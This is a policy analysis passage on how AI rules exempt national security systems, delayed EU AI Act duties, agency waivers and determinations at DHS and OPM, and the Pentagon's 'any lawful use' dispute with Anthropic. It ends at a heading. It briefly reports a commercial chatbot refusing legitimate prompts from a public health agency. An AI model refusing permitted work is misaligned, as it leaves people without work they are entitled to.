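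The Defense Department is only partly exempt from the civilian rules, which cover its routine office systems but not its "national security systems". Federal law defines these as systems that involve intelligence, code-making or code-breaking, or the command of forces or weapons, or that are critical to military or intelligence missions. Payroll and personnel software doesn't count as mission-critical. But the definition also includes any system that an agency must protect at all times under classification procedures, so classifying a system can exempt it from the civilian rules.

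The Pentagon is also exempt from the federal AI inventory. If it used an AI system to help decide which civilian employees to dismiss, that system could have to meet OMB's minimum safeguards, but the employees could not learn from the inventory that it existed.

### The 2024 memorandum and its replacement

National security systems were exempt from the civilian AI rules, but for about nineteen months they had roughly comparable rules of their own. In October 2024, President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25, which came with a framework of safeguards. The framework banned some uses, such as tracking people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights or removing humans from decisions to use nuclear weapons. For uses with a high impact on people, it required risk assessment, testing, human oversight and a yearly inventory. Senior officials could waive the safeguards, and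 the agencies mostly oversaw their own compliance.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump rescinded the memorandum and its associated guidance. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) replaced them and directs agencies to adopt AI faster and remove unnecessary barriers to adoption. It still bars agencies from using AI to censor speech, embed ideological bias or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". The ban on unlawful surveillance adds little, because such surveillance was already unlawful and, as the purchases of location data show, agencies and their critics usually disagree about whether a practice is lawful.

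The memorandum also makes commanders and agency heads "responsible and accountable" for protecting civil liberties, but an officer would mostly answer to a superior who may have wanted the system used. The memorandum ends with the standard statement that it creates no right enforceable against the government, so someone an agency wronged could not sue for a breach of the memorandum itself.

The detailed safeguards were due within 90 days, by 3 September 2026. The memorandum assigned them to OMB and the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body that sets security policy for national security systems. It told both to keep the new policy close to the civilian rules "to the extent appropriate", and it promised a classified annex. By early December 2026 the government had apparently not published the policy, so outsiders could not compare it with the bans it was meant to replace.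 The government may have issued a policy privately, and the agencies' older internal rules did not lapse in June, because the memorandum tells agencies to update them only after the new guidance appears.

If the policy turns out to match the civilian rules and requires reporting to Congress, the first premise of the charge would be much weaker for American intelligence and defence. But the drafters decide how closely it should match those rules, and a president can cancel it as quickly as the current one cancelled the 2024 framework.

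Commentators read the memorandum differently. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) argues that its commitment to constitutional rights is only nominal. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees the memorandum and an executive order on AI security from the same week as a turn towards caution by an administration that had placed fairly few limits on technology firms. Both may be right, because the memorandum increases the government's control over its suppliers, for example by requiring that no company be able to disable a system the military relies on, but does less to limit what agencies do with those systems.

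### The later start date

European lawmakers exempted AI systems by date as well as by purpose or user. The AI Act's duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, which include those used in policing, migration, employment and public benefits, were to start on 2 August 2026. Less than four weeks before that date, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027. High-risk AI inside regulated products has until 2 August 2028. The bans in Article 5, including the one on live facial recognition, have applied since February 2025.

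The sixteen-month delay matters more than its length suggests because of Article 111. Systems put on the market or into service before the start date are generally exempt from the high-risk duties unless their design later changes significantly. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by a network of European digital rights groups and allies including Amnesty International, warns that this gives providers a reason to launch before the deadline.

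According to EDRi, the text that negotiators agreed in May 2026 requires public authorities, and those who run systems for them, to bring old systems into compliance by 2 August 2030. The 2024 Act set a later deadline of 31 December 2030 for AI components of the EU's own large databases on borders, visas, asylum and foreigners' criminal records, if those components entered service before 2 August 2027. Border guards, police and visa officers use these databases, but the August deadline applies to national and local authorities' own systems, including a police force's own software.

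### A benefits system launched in November 2027

Suppose a city's welfare office starts using software in November 2027 that scores benefit claimants and recommends whose payments to stop. The Act's high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to decide who gets essential benefits. The table shows when the high-risk duties would apply to this system and to two others that differ only in launch date, if nobody significantly changes the design.

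| Launch | Duties apply under the 2024 dates | Duties apply after the 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | By 2 August 2030 | By 2 August 2030 |
| November 2027 | From launch | By 2 August 2030 |
| January 2028 | From launch | From launch |

Because of the postponement, the city can run the November system for up to two years and nine months without being subject to the high-risk duties. During that time the Act does not require it to have a risk management system for the software, keep the logs the Act prescribes, or assess the effect on claimants' fundamental rights. If the city had waited until January to use the same software on the same claimants, it would have had to do all of this from the first day.

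A significant change of design would bring the duties forward, which could discourage improvement. If the office learned in 2028 that its software wrongly flagged single parents, a patch might leave the system exempt, while a thorough redesign might not. The test is also awkward to apply. The recitals equate a significant change with what the Act calls a substantial modification, a change that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose and that the provider did not plan for in the initial conformity assessment. This assessment is the procedure for showing that a system meets the Act's requirements. A system that predates the duties may never have had one, so there might be no plan to compare the change with.

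Claimants would have some protection in the meantime. EU data-protection law restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing, and national administrative law generally lets people challenge the loss of a benefit. The Act's ban on social scoring already applies, though it covers only treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate, or that uses data from an unrelated context. These rules might well be enough for a claimant who appeals, but they would protect her less if she didn't know that software had selected her.

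In August 2030, the city will have to assess the system's impact on fundamental rights. EDRi welcomes the decision to keep this duty but has doubts about a provision that lets an authority refer to its data-protection assessment instead of repeating the work. According to the paper, most data-protection assessments focus on data security in practice. A city might cite an old assessment and overlook harms unrelated to personal data, such as the effects of automating the decision at all.

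### The case for the exemptions, and the replies

The EU has a legal reason for excluding national security from the AI Act. The EU treaty leaves national security to the member states, so regulating spy agencies would have invited a court challenge and probably resistance from governments. Critics who accept this can still object to the lack of rules, but that objection is better directed at national parliaments, which remain free to write equivalent rules for their own services. The treaty argument doesn't justify the American exemptions, because Congress and the president both have authority over the intelligence agencies.

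Secrecy is a better argument for keeping records closed than for having no rules. If a hostile state learned which software an agency used and how often it failed, it could work out how to evade that software. This is a good reason not to publish the records, but it doesn't show that the agency should be free to skip testing or that an inspector with a security clearance should have nothing to inspect. The EU's rules for police suggest that a middle course is possible, with a closed register and a procedure for emergencies. The 2024 American framework was a public document that applied to secret systems without having to reveal any of them. Independent approval does take time, and an officer defending a ship against missiles can't wait for a judge, but that supports an exemption for weapons in combat better than one for an intelligence agency's recruitment software.

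Supporters also say that exempt agencies already answer to other bodies, such as inspectors general, congressional committees and, in Europe, the European Court of Human Rights. In 2021 that court held that Britain's bulk interception of communications violated the right to privacy, partly because no independent body had authorised it. But the applicants went to court only after Edward Snowden leaked documents about the surveillance in 2013.

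A report of 14 October 2026 by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including tools that identify targets and process surveillance. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes the findings. Auditors surveyed one official from each project about a 2021 memo that sets out six tenets for responsible AI. Four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the tenets, three didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment, and six said their teams had identified risks in using the system in real operations. The office that helps teach staff about the guidelines had filled three of its ten posts as of February.

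Ten projects are too few to describe the whole department, and some were at an early stage. Most teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. The report does show that an outside auditor can examine military AI projects and publish its findings, which supports the claim that other oversight exists. That oversight is limited, though, because the tenets are in a memo rather than a binding department instruction, and a team that ignored them might have broken no rule. The GAO recommended that the Pentagon clarify the responsibilities of the office that oversees the tenets and address that office's staff shortage. The Pentagon agreed but had done neither by 22 October, and the GAO can't compel it to. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had argued in January that moving too slowly on military AI was a greater danger than "the impacts of imperfect alignment".

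The EU's postponement has a more practical justification. The technical standards that tell providers in detail how to meet the Act's general requirements were not ready, and neither was much of the official guidance. Without them, a small authority might have spent heavily on compliance and still got it wrong. EDRi replies that the Commission should have supplied the guidance and funded the regulators instead of reopening the law, and that public bodies still have to prepare for the same duties. It also fears a precedent, because lobbyists have now seen that they can get a deadline moved just before it arrives. If so, the 2030 deadline for public authorities may also be postponed.

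Unready standards can justify a later start date, but they don't explain why a system launched just before that date should stay exempt until 2030. Older systems are usually exempted out of fairness to people who built or bought them before they could know the rules. That is a good reason to exempt a city that bought its software in 2019, but a city that launches a system in November 2027 will have known for more than a year exactly which duties begin in December.

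## How an agency takes a system out of the rules: definitions, pilots and waivers

Legislators and presidents decide which bodies a rule exempts and when it starts, but an agency can often take one of its own systems out of the American rules that do apply to it. The rules for civilian agencies are in M-25-21, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), and the strictest of them cover only high-impact AI. Before deploying a high-impact system, an agency must test it and write an impact assessment, which someone outside the development team reviews and a named person signs. The agency must then monitor the system, train the operators, provide human oversight and, when appropriate, let people appeal. OMB gave agencies until 3 April 2026 to document all this and told them to stop using any high-impact system that fell short.

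A system can fall outside these duties at five points, and at each one someone inside the agency decides whether it does.

### The five gates

OMB's definition of AI excludes software "whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules". It therefore covers even a simple program that has learned from past cases which benefit claims look fraudulent, but not one that stops a payment whenever reported income passes a fixed limit. The distinction has some technical logic, because learned rules are harder to inspect and can fail in ways that nobody wrote down, but it means little to the person whose payment stops. Robodebt, Australia's automated welfare-debt scheme, applied a fixed formula, so OMB's memo M-25-21 would probably not have covered it.

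An agency that decides its software isn't AI does not have to record the decision. In an earlier audit, GAO found that DHS did not verify whether the entries in its inventory were AI, and that one of the two cybersecurity uses listed was not AI. AI that an agency wrongly leaves out is harder to catch, because there is no entry for an auditor to check.

Software that counts as AI can still fall outside the rules if its output isn't "a principal basis" for a decision that seriously affects people, which is the test for high-impact AI. Because the wording is "a" rather than "the" principal basis, one decision can have several. OMB did not define "principal". It noted that AI can be part of a sensitive process without being a principal basis for the outcome, but also that a use can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight".

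OMB then listed fifteen categories that it presumes to be high-impact, including biometric identification by law enforcement, risk assessments of visa and asylum applicants, decisions about benefits, and hiring. An "appropriate agency official" can determine that a use in one of these categories is not high-impact. The official must send written documentation to the agency's chief AI officer, who can reverse the determination at any time. The official need not consult anyone independent, and may well be the person who wants to use the tool. The presumption is also oddly drafted, because it applies to AI "that serves as a principal basis" for a decision, which is usually the point the official disputes.

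Pilots are exempt from the minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them. The agency should let people opt in or out "when possible" and must still apply the practices "where practicable". OMB set no maximum number of people or months for a pilot. Langevin (2026), in *Who Governs Government AI?*, an analysis for the Federation of American Scientists, points out that the Biden administration's 2024 memorandum had no equivalent exemption. Agencies need a way to try a tool before they commit to it, but the people they try it on may not know they are part of a test.

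An agency's chief AI officer can also waive one or more of the minimum practices for a particular system, on the grounds that meeting the requirement would either increase the overall risk to safety or rights or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The first ground might apply to a veterans' hospital that would otherwise have to switch off a working alarm until it finished the paperwork. The second depends largely on what the agency considers critical. Langevin describes this standard as more permissive than the Biden-era one, but the Trump administration inherited the wording. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, quoted the same words from the earlier rules and called them "a significant loophole".

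The table shows what M-25-21 requires at each gate.

| Gate | Who decides | Written record | Report to OMB | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The software is not AI | The agency | None | None | None |
| The output is not a principal basis, in a use outside the presumed categories | The agency | No reasons required | Inventory entry | Inventory entry |
| A use in a presumed category is not high-impact | An "appropriate" official | Documentation sent to the chief AI officer | On request | Summary with reasons |
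| The use is a pilot | Chief AI officer | Certification, tracked centrally | Inventory entry | Inventory entry |
| The agency needs a waiver | Chief AI officer, who cannot delegate | Risk assessment and written determination, with yearly recertification | Within 30 days, with the supporting evidence | Summary with reasons |

(For determinations, M-25-21 is inconsistent. The main text has agencies hand them over when OMB asks, while a list of deadlines at the end tells agencies to report them every year.)

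Of the three routes, waivers require the most paperwork and are the only one where the chief AI officer must justify the decision to OMB without being asked. An official who wants to avoid scrutiny is therefore better off arguing that a tool was never high-impact than requesting a waiver. People who think an agency misclassified a tool probably can't sue under M-25-21, because OMB wrote that the memo creates no rights for the public.

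### Mobile Fortify at each gate

Mobile Fortify, the face-scanning app that immigration agents use on people they stop, shows how these rules work in practice. ICE began using it on 20 May 2025. An agent photographs a face, a fingerprint or an identity document, and the app sends the image to matching systems run by Customs and Border Protection (CBP), another DHS agency. Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) reports that the government databases behind the app hold more than 1.2 billion face images.

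Modern face matching relies on machine learning, so the app is AI under OMB's definition. ICE states in its inventory entry that it does not own, train, test or evaluate the models, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). The app is still subject to the rules because M-25-21 covers AI that an agency uses, whoever built it. An agency without access to a model has to test it in other ways, such as by sending it queries and checking the answers. Biometric Update reports that CBP uses the same matching systems to check travellers at airports and border crossings, and that CBP lists those uses as high-impact too.

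ICE could have argued that the agent, not the match, is the basis for detaining someone. That would have been hard to reconcile with instructions in a leaked email, quoted by the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, to use the app on "people whose identity ICE officers do not know". An officer who doesn't know who someone is may have little to go on except the match. ICE lists the app as high-impact and as deployed, so it has claimed neither a contrary determination nor a pilot. The published accounts of the entry mention no waiver.

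None of these routes out of the rules therefore applied to the app, yet ICE used it for months without the safeguards. In January 2026, ICE had not completed an impact assessment or identified the app's potential impacts, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). It also had no finished protocols for monitoring harm, no fail-safe and no appeal process. MeriTalk reports that DHS was still working on training for the operators.

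The one-year deadline probably made this lawful under M-25-21 until April 2026, although the memorandum also tells agencies to finish the impact assessment before they deploy a system. After 3 April, ICE had to have completed safeguards or a waiver, or stop using the app. DHS did not post a revised inventory until July. The revised entry, dated 12 June, states that "sufficient monitoring protocols have been established", but gives no monitoring results or error rate. ICE complied if it finished the work by 3 April, but if it finished in May without a waiver, its use of the app in April was a breach.

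ICE also had a shortcut under privacy law. EPIC (2025) complained in a coalition letter that ICE had not done a privacy impact assessment for the app. DHS's preliminary analysis had concluded that one was necessary, but the privacy officers at ICE and CBP decided that existing documents were sufficient.

### Human review as a reason to leave

DHS has mostly taken systems out of the rules by determining that they are not high-impact. In January it listed 51 active uses as high-impact, 108 as not high-impact, and 46 as presumed high-impact but "determined not". These determinations removed almost half of the 97 uses that were either high-impact or presumed to be. For most of the 46, according to FedScoop, DHS reasoned that the tool only supports a decision and is not a principal basis for it.

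One of these tools is Enhanced Lead Identification & Targeting for Enforcement (ELITE), which Palantir supplies to ICE. It uses generative AI to pull addresses out of records such as rap sheets and warrants. DHS says that the outputs are "limited to normalized address data" and that officers validate leads before deciding what to do. This is a fair argument about the person ICE is looking for, because the case against that person comes from an immigration file, not the software. The argument is weaker for anyone else who lives at the address. If the record is five years old and a different family has moved in, the software's output may be the main reason officers are at their door. Whether ELITE is a principal basis for the visit depends on what officers check the address against.

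Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, criticizes the department's reasoning more broadly, arguing that an AI system has already chosen what to include and what to ignore before anyone sees its output, and that a reviewer can't unsee the result. Froude's main example is a surveillance tower on the border that detects people and alerts agents. DHS determined that the tower isn't high-impact, reasoning that the AI "merely alerts" agents to things it was trained to detect. Froude replies that agents can't watch the whole border themselves, so the alerts determine where they go.

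The argument about influence is too broad. Nearly every tool an official consults has some influence, and OMB reserved the category for outputs that are a principal basis for a decision. The tower is also a less clear example than Froude suggests, because an agent who looks at the image can see at once whether it shows a person or a cow. The agent can't so easily tell whether the person has a right to be there, but the software doesn't make that judgment. Froude also implies that DHS kept all of its immigration enforcement tools out of the category, but Mobile Fortify is in it.

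Froude is right on the narrower point, however. OMB wrote that a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight, so human review of a tool's output is not enough reason for DHS to take the tool out of the rules. DHS also has to show that the reviewer has some other basis for the decision.

### The hiring memo

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, has given the most detailed official account of what that other basis might be. OPM's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026), issued on 27 August, lists four uses as generally not high-impact: drafting job announcements, helping to evaluate applicants, checking files before an offer, and studying how well hiring works overall. OPM wanted to encourage adoption. By its count, hiring takes 87 days on average, and OPM's chief information officer argued that "overly cautious"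 agencies were treating any use of AI in hiring as high-impact.

OPM's test depends on what justifies the decision. If an official reviews the underlying record, evaluates it against the job's requirements and reaches a conclusion from it, the justification is the official's judgement, not the AI's output. OPM states that human oversight alone doesn't exempt a tool. If officials in practice approve the AI's outputs without independent review, the agency must treat the use as high-impact. If the recommendation is against an applicant and the official merely repeats the AI's reasons, the AI is a principal basis for the decision.

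This test is better than the one DHS seems to use, because an auditor could apply it by reading a sample of files. But it removes much of the reason to buy the software. If 500 people apply for a job and each application takes 20 minutes to read, reading them all takes about 167 hours. An official who does that saves little time, but relying on the summaries instead makes the tool high-impact by OPM's standard. The agencies under the most pressure to use such a tool are also the most likely to skip the reading. OPM extends the analysis even to tools that score or rank candidates, with conditions. The first is that an official reviews and certifies the scoring plan and the results.

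Alder (2026) reports in *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* that Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, welcomed the memo's clear instructions but objected that a tool can strongly affect who gets a job without counting as high-impact. OPM would presumably reply that other duties remain. For example, agencies must still respect veterans' preference, keep each hiring decision auditable and document any determination for the chief AI officer.

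In January 2026, ICE began using a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4 to review résumés and score candidates. It classed the tool as high-impact while testing and the impact assessment were still under way, and had retired it by July.

### Europe's self-assessment

The EU AI Act has a comparable gate. Its list of high-risk uses covers areas such as hiring, benefits and policing, but Article 6(3) lets a provider conclude that a system in one of these areas is not high-risk. (The provider is whoever develops the system or has it developed, which can be a public authority.) The system must pose no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of decisions, and it must meet at least one of four conditions:

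- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
- it detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- it does preparatory work for an assessment.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk, whatever else is true of it.

The provider must document its assessment before launch, register the system in the EU database and show the documentation to national authorities on request. A market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act, can overrule the classification. A provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules can be fined. The American rules have no equivalent outside check. The EU provisions take effect with the other high-risk duties in December 2027.

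Software that ranks job applicants almost certainly profiles them, since it evaluates how well each is likely to do the job. Because of the ban on exempting software that profiles people, a European authority couldn't take it out of the rules by having an official review the ranking, as an American agency might under OPM's memo. An address extractor like ELITE would have a better chance of being exempted, because turning documents into structured data is close to the Act's idea of a narrow procedural task.

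For police and migration systems, though, the registration goes into the closed section of the database. Under the 2024 text, the entry also omits the condition the provider relied on and its summary of the grounds, so supervisors would have to ask for the reasons. On this point, outsiders can learn more from the DHS inventory, which usually gives a sentence or two of explanation, than they could from the European register.

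### A department that can waive its own bans

DHS also has its own AI policy, Directive 139-08, which the Biden administration issued in its final days, according to FedScoop. The directive bans some uses of AI, including improper "systemic or large-scale monitoring, surveillance, or tracking of individuals". ExecutiveGov reported that it also banned improper targeting or profiling of people by characteristics such as race or national origin.

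A revised version of the DHS AI directive took effect in September 2026, and the department released it quietly the next month. Wilkinson (2026), in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, reports that most of it is unchanged, including the ban on large-scale monitoring. But the chief AI officer can now waive any requirement, including the bans.

The waiver must be consistent with law, regulation and government-wide policy, including M-25-21. The chief AI officer therefore can't use the directive to avoid M-25-21's yearly recertification, its duty to publish or its two grounds for a waiver. But M-25-21 doesn't list prohibited uses. The bans are the department's own, and once the officer waives one, only general law limits that use. Discrimination law and the Constitution would still forbid much racial profiling. The legal limits on large-scale monitoring are far weaker, as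 agencies' purchases of location data show.

The waiver matters even though a department can always repeal bans it wrote itself, because a repeal produces a new text that people can read. Tom Bowman, also of the Center for Democracy & Technology, objects that the new clause lets the officer lift a ban without independent review, notice to Congress or the public, or an expiry date.

The clause could soon matter for a $125 million contract that ICE awarded to Thomson Reuters Special Services in September. The services would allow ICE to monitor a million people and identify potentially criminal or fraudulent behaviour in advance. ICE says it will assess whether any use of AI under the contract is consistent with the directive. No public record shows that the officer has waived the ban for this contract, and ICE might not need a waiver if it decides that the monitoring is not improper.

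### The agencies' case and the public record

Agencies have good reasons to want some discretion. No list of categories can settle every case, and a medical tool carries different risks from a translation tool, which is why Langevin, who worries about uneven protection, still thinks agencies should assess risk in their own setting. Waivers are also useful in emergencies. If an agency needs a mapping tool the day after a hurricane, people could die during a month of testing. A category that includes everything isn't useful either. If DHS had not excluded the 46 uses, the same staff would have had nearly twice as many systems to test and monitor.

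The emergency argument applies to waivers but hardly at all to determinations. ELITE, for example, isn't a response to an emergency. The argument about staff is stronger, but it undermines agencies that take tools out of the rules because a person reviews the output. In October 2026 an IT official at the Agriculture Department called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). An agency without enough staff to run the safeguards may also lack the staff for the review that was supposed to make them unnecessary. As OPM reminds agencies, a high-impact label also doesn't stop them from using a tool. Wrongly withholding the label can lead to someone losing a job or their liberty, which is worse than the extra testing and paperwork that result from wrongly applying it.

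These arguments for discretion would be easier to accept if agencies consistently published how they use it. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of 20 agencies' AI inventories and recommended that DHS complete its own. EconoTimes reports that by February 2026 GAO had found the required information in DHS's January inventory. That is an improvement, but GAO checked what the inventory contained, not whether the systems worked, and an answer such as "in progress" can fill a field while telling readers little. An earlier audit by the DHS inspector general found 66 uses on the department's internal list that it had omitted from the public one without formal justification.

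In July, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) revised its AI inventory and moved a few uses from high-impact to "determined not" high-impact, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). One was a visa database with facial recognition, which DHS said works as an advanced search function. Another was a Customs and Border Protection tool that travellers use to verify their identity. DHS gave no reason for that change and deleted the safeguard information it had published about the tool in January. It also moved a Transportation Security Administration screening tool up to high-impact.

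DHS changed its listing of ICE's licence-plate reader back to a pilot. It had listed the reader as operational since September 2025, with its safeguards still in progress, and the revised entry drops the safeguard fields without explaining the change. A pilot has to be limited in scale and duration, so if the reader was still in ordinary use across the agency, calling it a pilot would break the rules rather than exploit a loophole. The entry doesn't give enough information to tell.

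Waivers are the hardest to assess because no government-wide count appears to be public. Langevin reviewed four agencies' compliance plans in March 2026 and found that the Labor Department and a small agency that supervises offenders expected to grant no waivers, while DHS and the General Services Administration had not disclosed a figure. Those two were not yet late, because agencies had until April to publish. Since then, M-25-21 has required each agency to publish a summary of every waiver, as far as law and policy allow, or state that it has none.

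## Contracts that allow any lawful use

The Pentagon doesn't need a waiver from the civilian AI rules for its national security systems, because the rules don't cover them, and Congress has left much of military AI to the Pentagon's own policies. The only limits the Pentagon can't change by itself may therefore be those in the contracts it signs to buy AI systems. In 2026 it set out to remove those limits by telling AI companies to accept a term allowing "any lawful use" of their products. When one company refused, the Pentagon labelled it a risk to national security.

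### How a purchase sets the limits

AI companies usually sell their models with a usage policy that lists what customers agree not to do with them. Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude, has supplied US defence and intelligence agencies since 2024. Its policy for the Defense Department allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Neither limit came from a statute. Tillipman, a scholar of government procurement law, calls this way of making rules "regulation by contract" in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026).

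A contract that allows any lawful use prohibits only what the law prohibits, so every gap in the law becomes a gap in the contract. Suppose a military unit has bought the browsing records of a million Americans and wants a language model to score each person's loyalty to the government. *All Lawful Use*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post by anonymous guest writers, gives loyalty scores as an example of what current law may permit with purchased data. If no law forbids the scoring, a contract that allows any lawful use would permit it, while one that bans mass domestic surveillance would not. The limits in an any-lawful-use contract can also change when policy changes. For example, the main rules on autonomous weapons are in a Pentagon directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite without asking Congress or the vendor.

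Even a strict contract gives limited protection, because it binds only the parties who sign it. The million people in the dataset are not parties, so they ordinarily could not sue over a breach. The vendor could object, but it might never learn of the breach. Anthropic couldn't see the department's prompts to Claude and had no technical means of enforcing its two prohibitions.

### The January memo and the civilian clause

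On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy memo that gave the department 180 days, until early July, to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract through which it buys AI services. He also told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman points out that this second instruction reaches beyond contracts, because a vendor can also build its policy into a model by training it to refuse certain requests. The model would still refuse them after the policy was removed from the contract.

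The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, has proposed a similar rule for civilian agencies. The clause would require vendors to allow use for any lawful government purpose, and their systems could not refuse to produce an output or analysis because of the vendor's "discretionary policies". The version GSA had published by March 2026 was a non-binding draft.

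Civilian agencies have a reasonable complaint about refusals. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic and its partners then worked to remove the obstacle. An agency that studies dangerous diseases will probably ask questions that a public chatbot should refuse to answer, and it shouldn't have to negotiate over each one.

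The GSA clause would remove less protection from civilian uses than from military ones, because OMB's M-25-21 requires testing and human oversight of high-impact AI whatever the contract allows. But an agency can decide that a tool isn't high-impact, and under the clause that tool would then be subject to neither OMB's safeguards nor the vendor's own limits.

### The dispute with Anthropic

The conflict began in autumn 2025, when the department wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its platform for generative AI, and told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on surveillance and weapons. It said that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, it worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended, and it argued that AI makes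 possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. This last argument is a judgement about policy, while the others are a manufacturer's judgements about its product.

On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might compromise national security systems, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company is a danger and the second that it is indispensable.

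Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some others. Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to conduct "any commercial activity" with the company. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's order to contractors. The formal designation followed on 3 March. On 4 March Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the memo justifying the designation, told Anthropic by email that the two sides were "very close" to agreement.

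Hours after Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later acknowledged that the deal was rushed, and he posted amended terms on 2 March after a public backlash. In May the Pentagon reached agreements with eight companies, about two months before the deadline in Hegseth's memo. One vendor's refusal therefore did little to limit what the Pentagon could buy.

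### Two courts and two statutes

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. One, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems. Congress requires challenges under the other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, to be heard by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on the first statute, section 3252, which covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions to it or otherwise subvert it. Lin read this as aimed at covert acts, whereas Anthropic had stated its conditions openly. The department had at first warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation, but it did not rebut evidence that the company could not access, alter or shut down a deployed model. The government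 then argued instead that Anthropic might poison a future version. Lin replied that many defence vendors could do the same with their updates.

The judge also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had denied the company a hearing before punishing it. She set aside the designation and Hegseth's order to contractors, and held that an injunction against the agencies was appropriate, but her ruling does not require the Pentagon to buy Claude.

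The D.C. Circuit ruled the other way on 25 September, by two votes to one. The 2018 Act covers manipulation by "any person", and the majority held that this needs no bad motive. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), published by CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, explains that the judges took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. On that reading, a company that trains its model not to do certain things can be a supply chain risk even if its reasons are honest. Anthropic said it had no remote "kill switch". According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour in each new version and that the department can't keep using old versions forever.

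Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" took its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage", and so required deceptive and subversive acts. She warned that the next vendor would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

| | California ruling | D.C. Circuit ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
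| Whose conduct counts | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Must the conduct be hostile? | Yes | No, according to the majority |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld |
| Position in November 2026 | Agencies may not enforce it | In force, with a request for rehearing pending |

The difference in wording explains much of the disagreement, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower statute. But the wording doesn't explain why the courts disagreed about speech. Lin found that the government would not have acted as it did over the contract terms alone. The D.C. Circuit agreed that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech but found that the department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its views. These findings are hard to reconcile because the two designations, though separate legal acts, came from the same officials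 in the same week.

For now, the label under the 2018 Act keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems and bars contractors from using it on defence contracts. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in the November article *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court would probably agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

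A vendor that insisted on limits used to risk losing the contract in question. Under the D.C. Circuit's reading, it also risks losing its sales to every contractor that would use its product on defence work. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures, including those that Lin blocked, could cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. A much smaller loss might put a smaller company out of business.

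### What OpenAI's contract rules out

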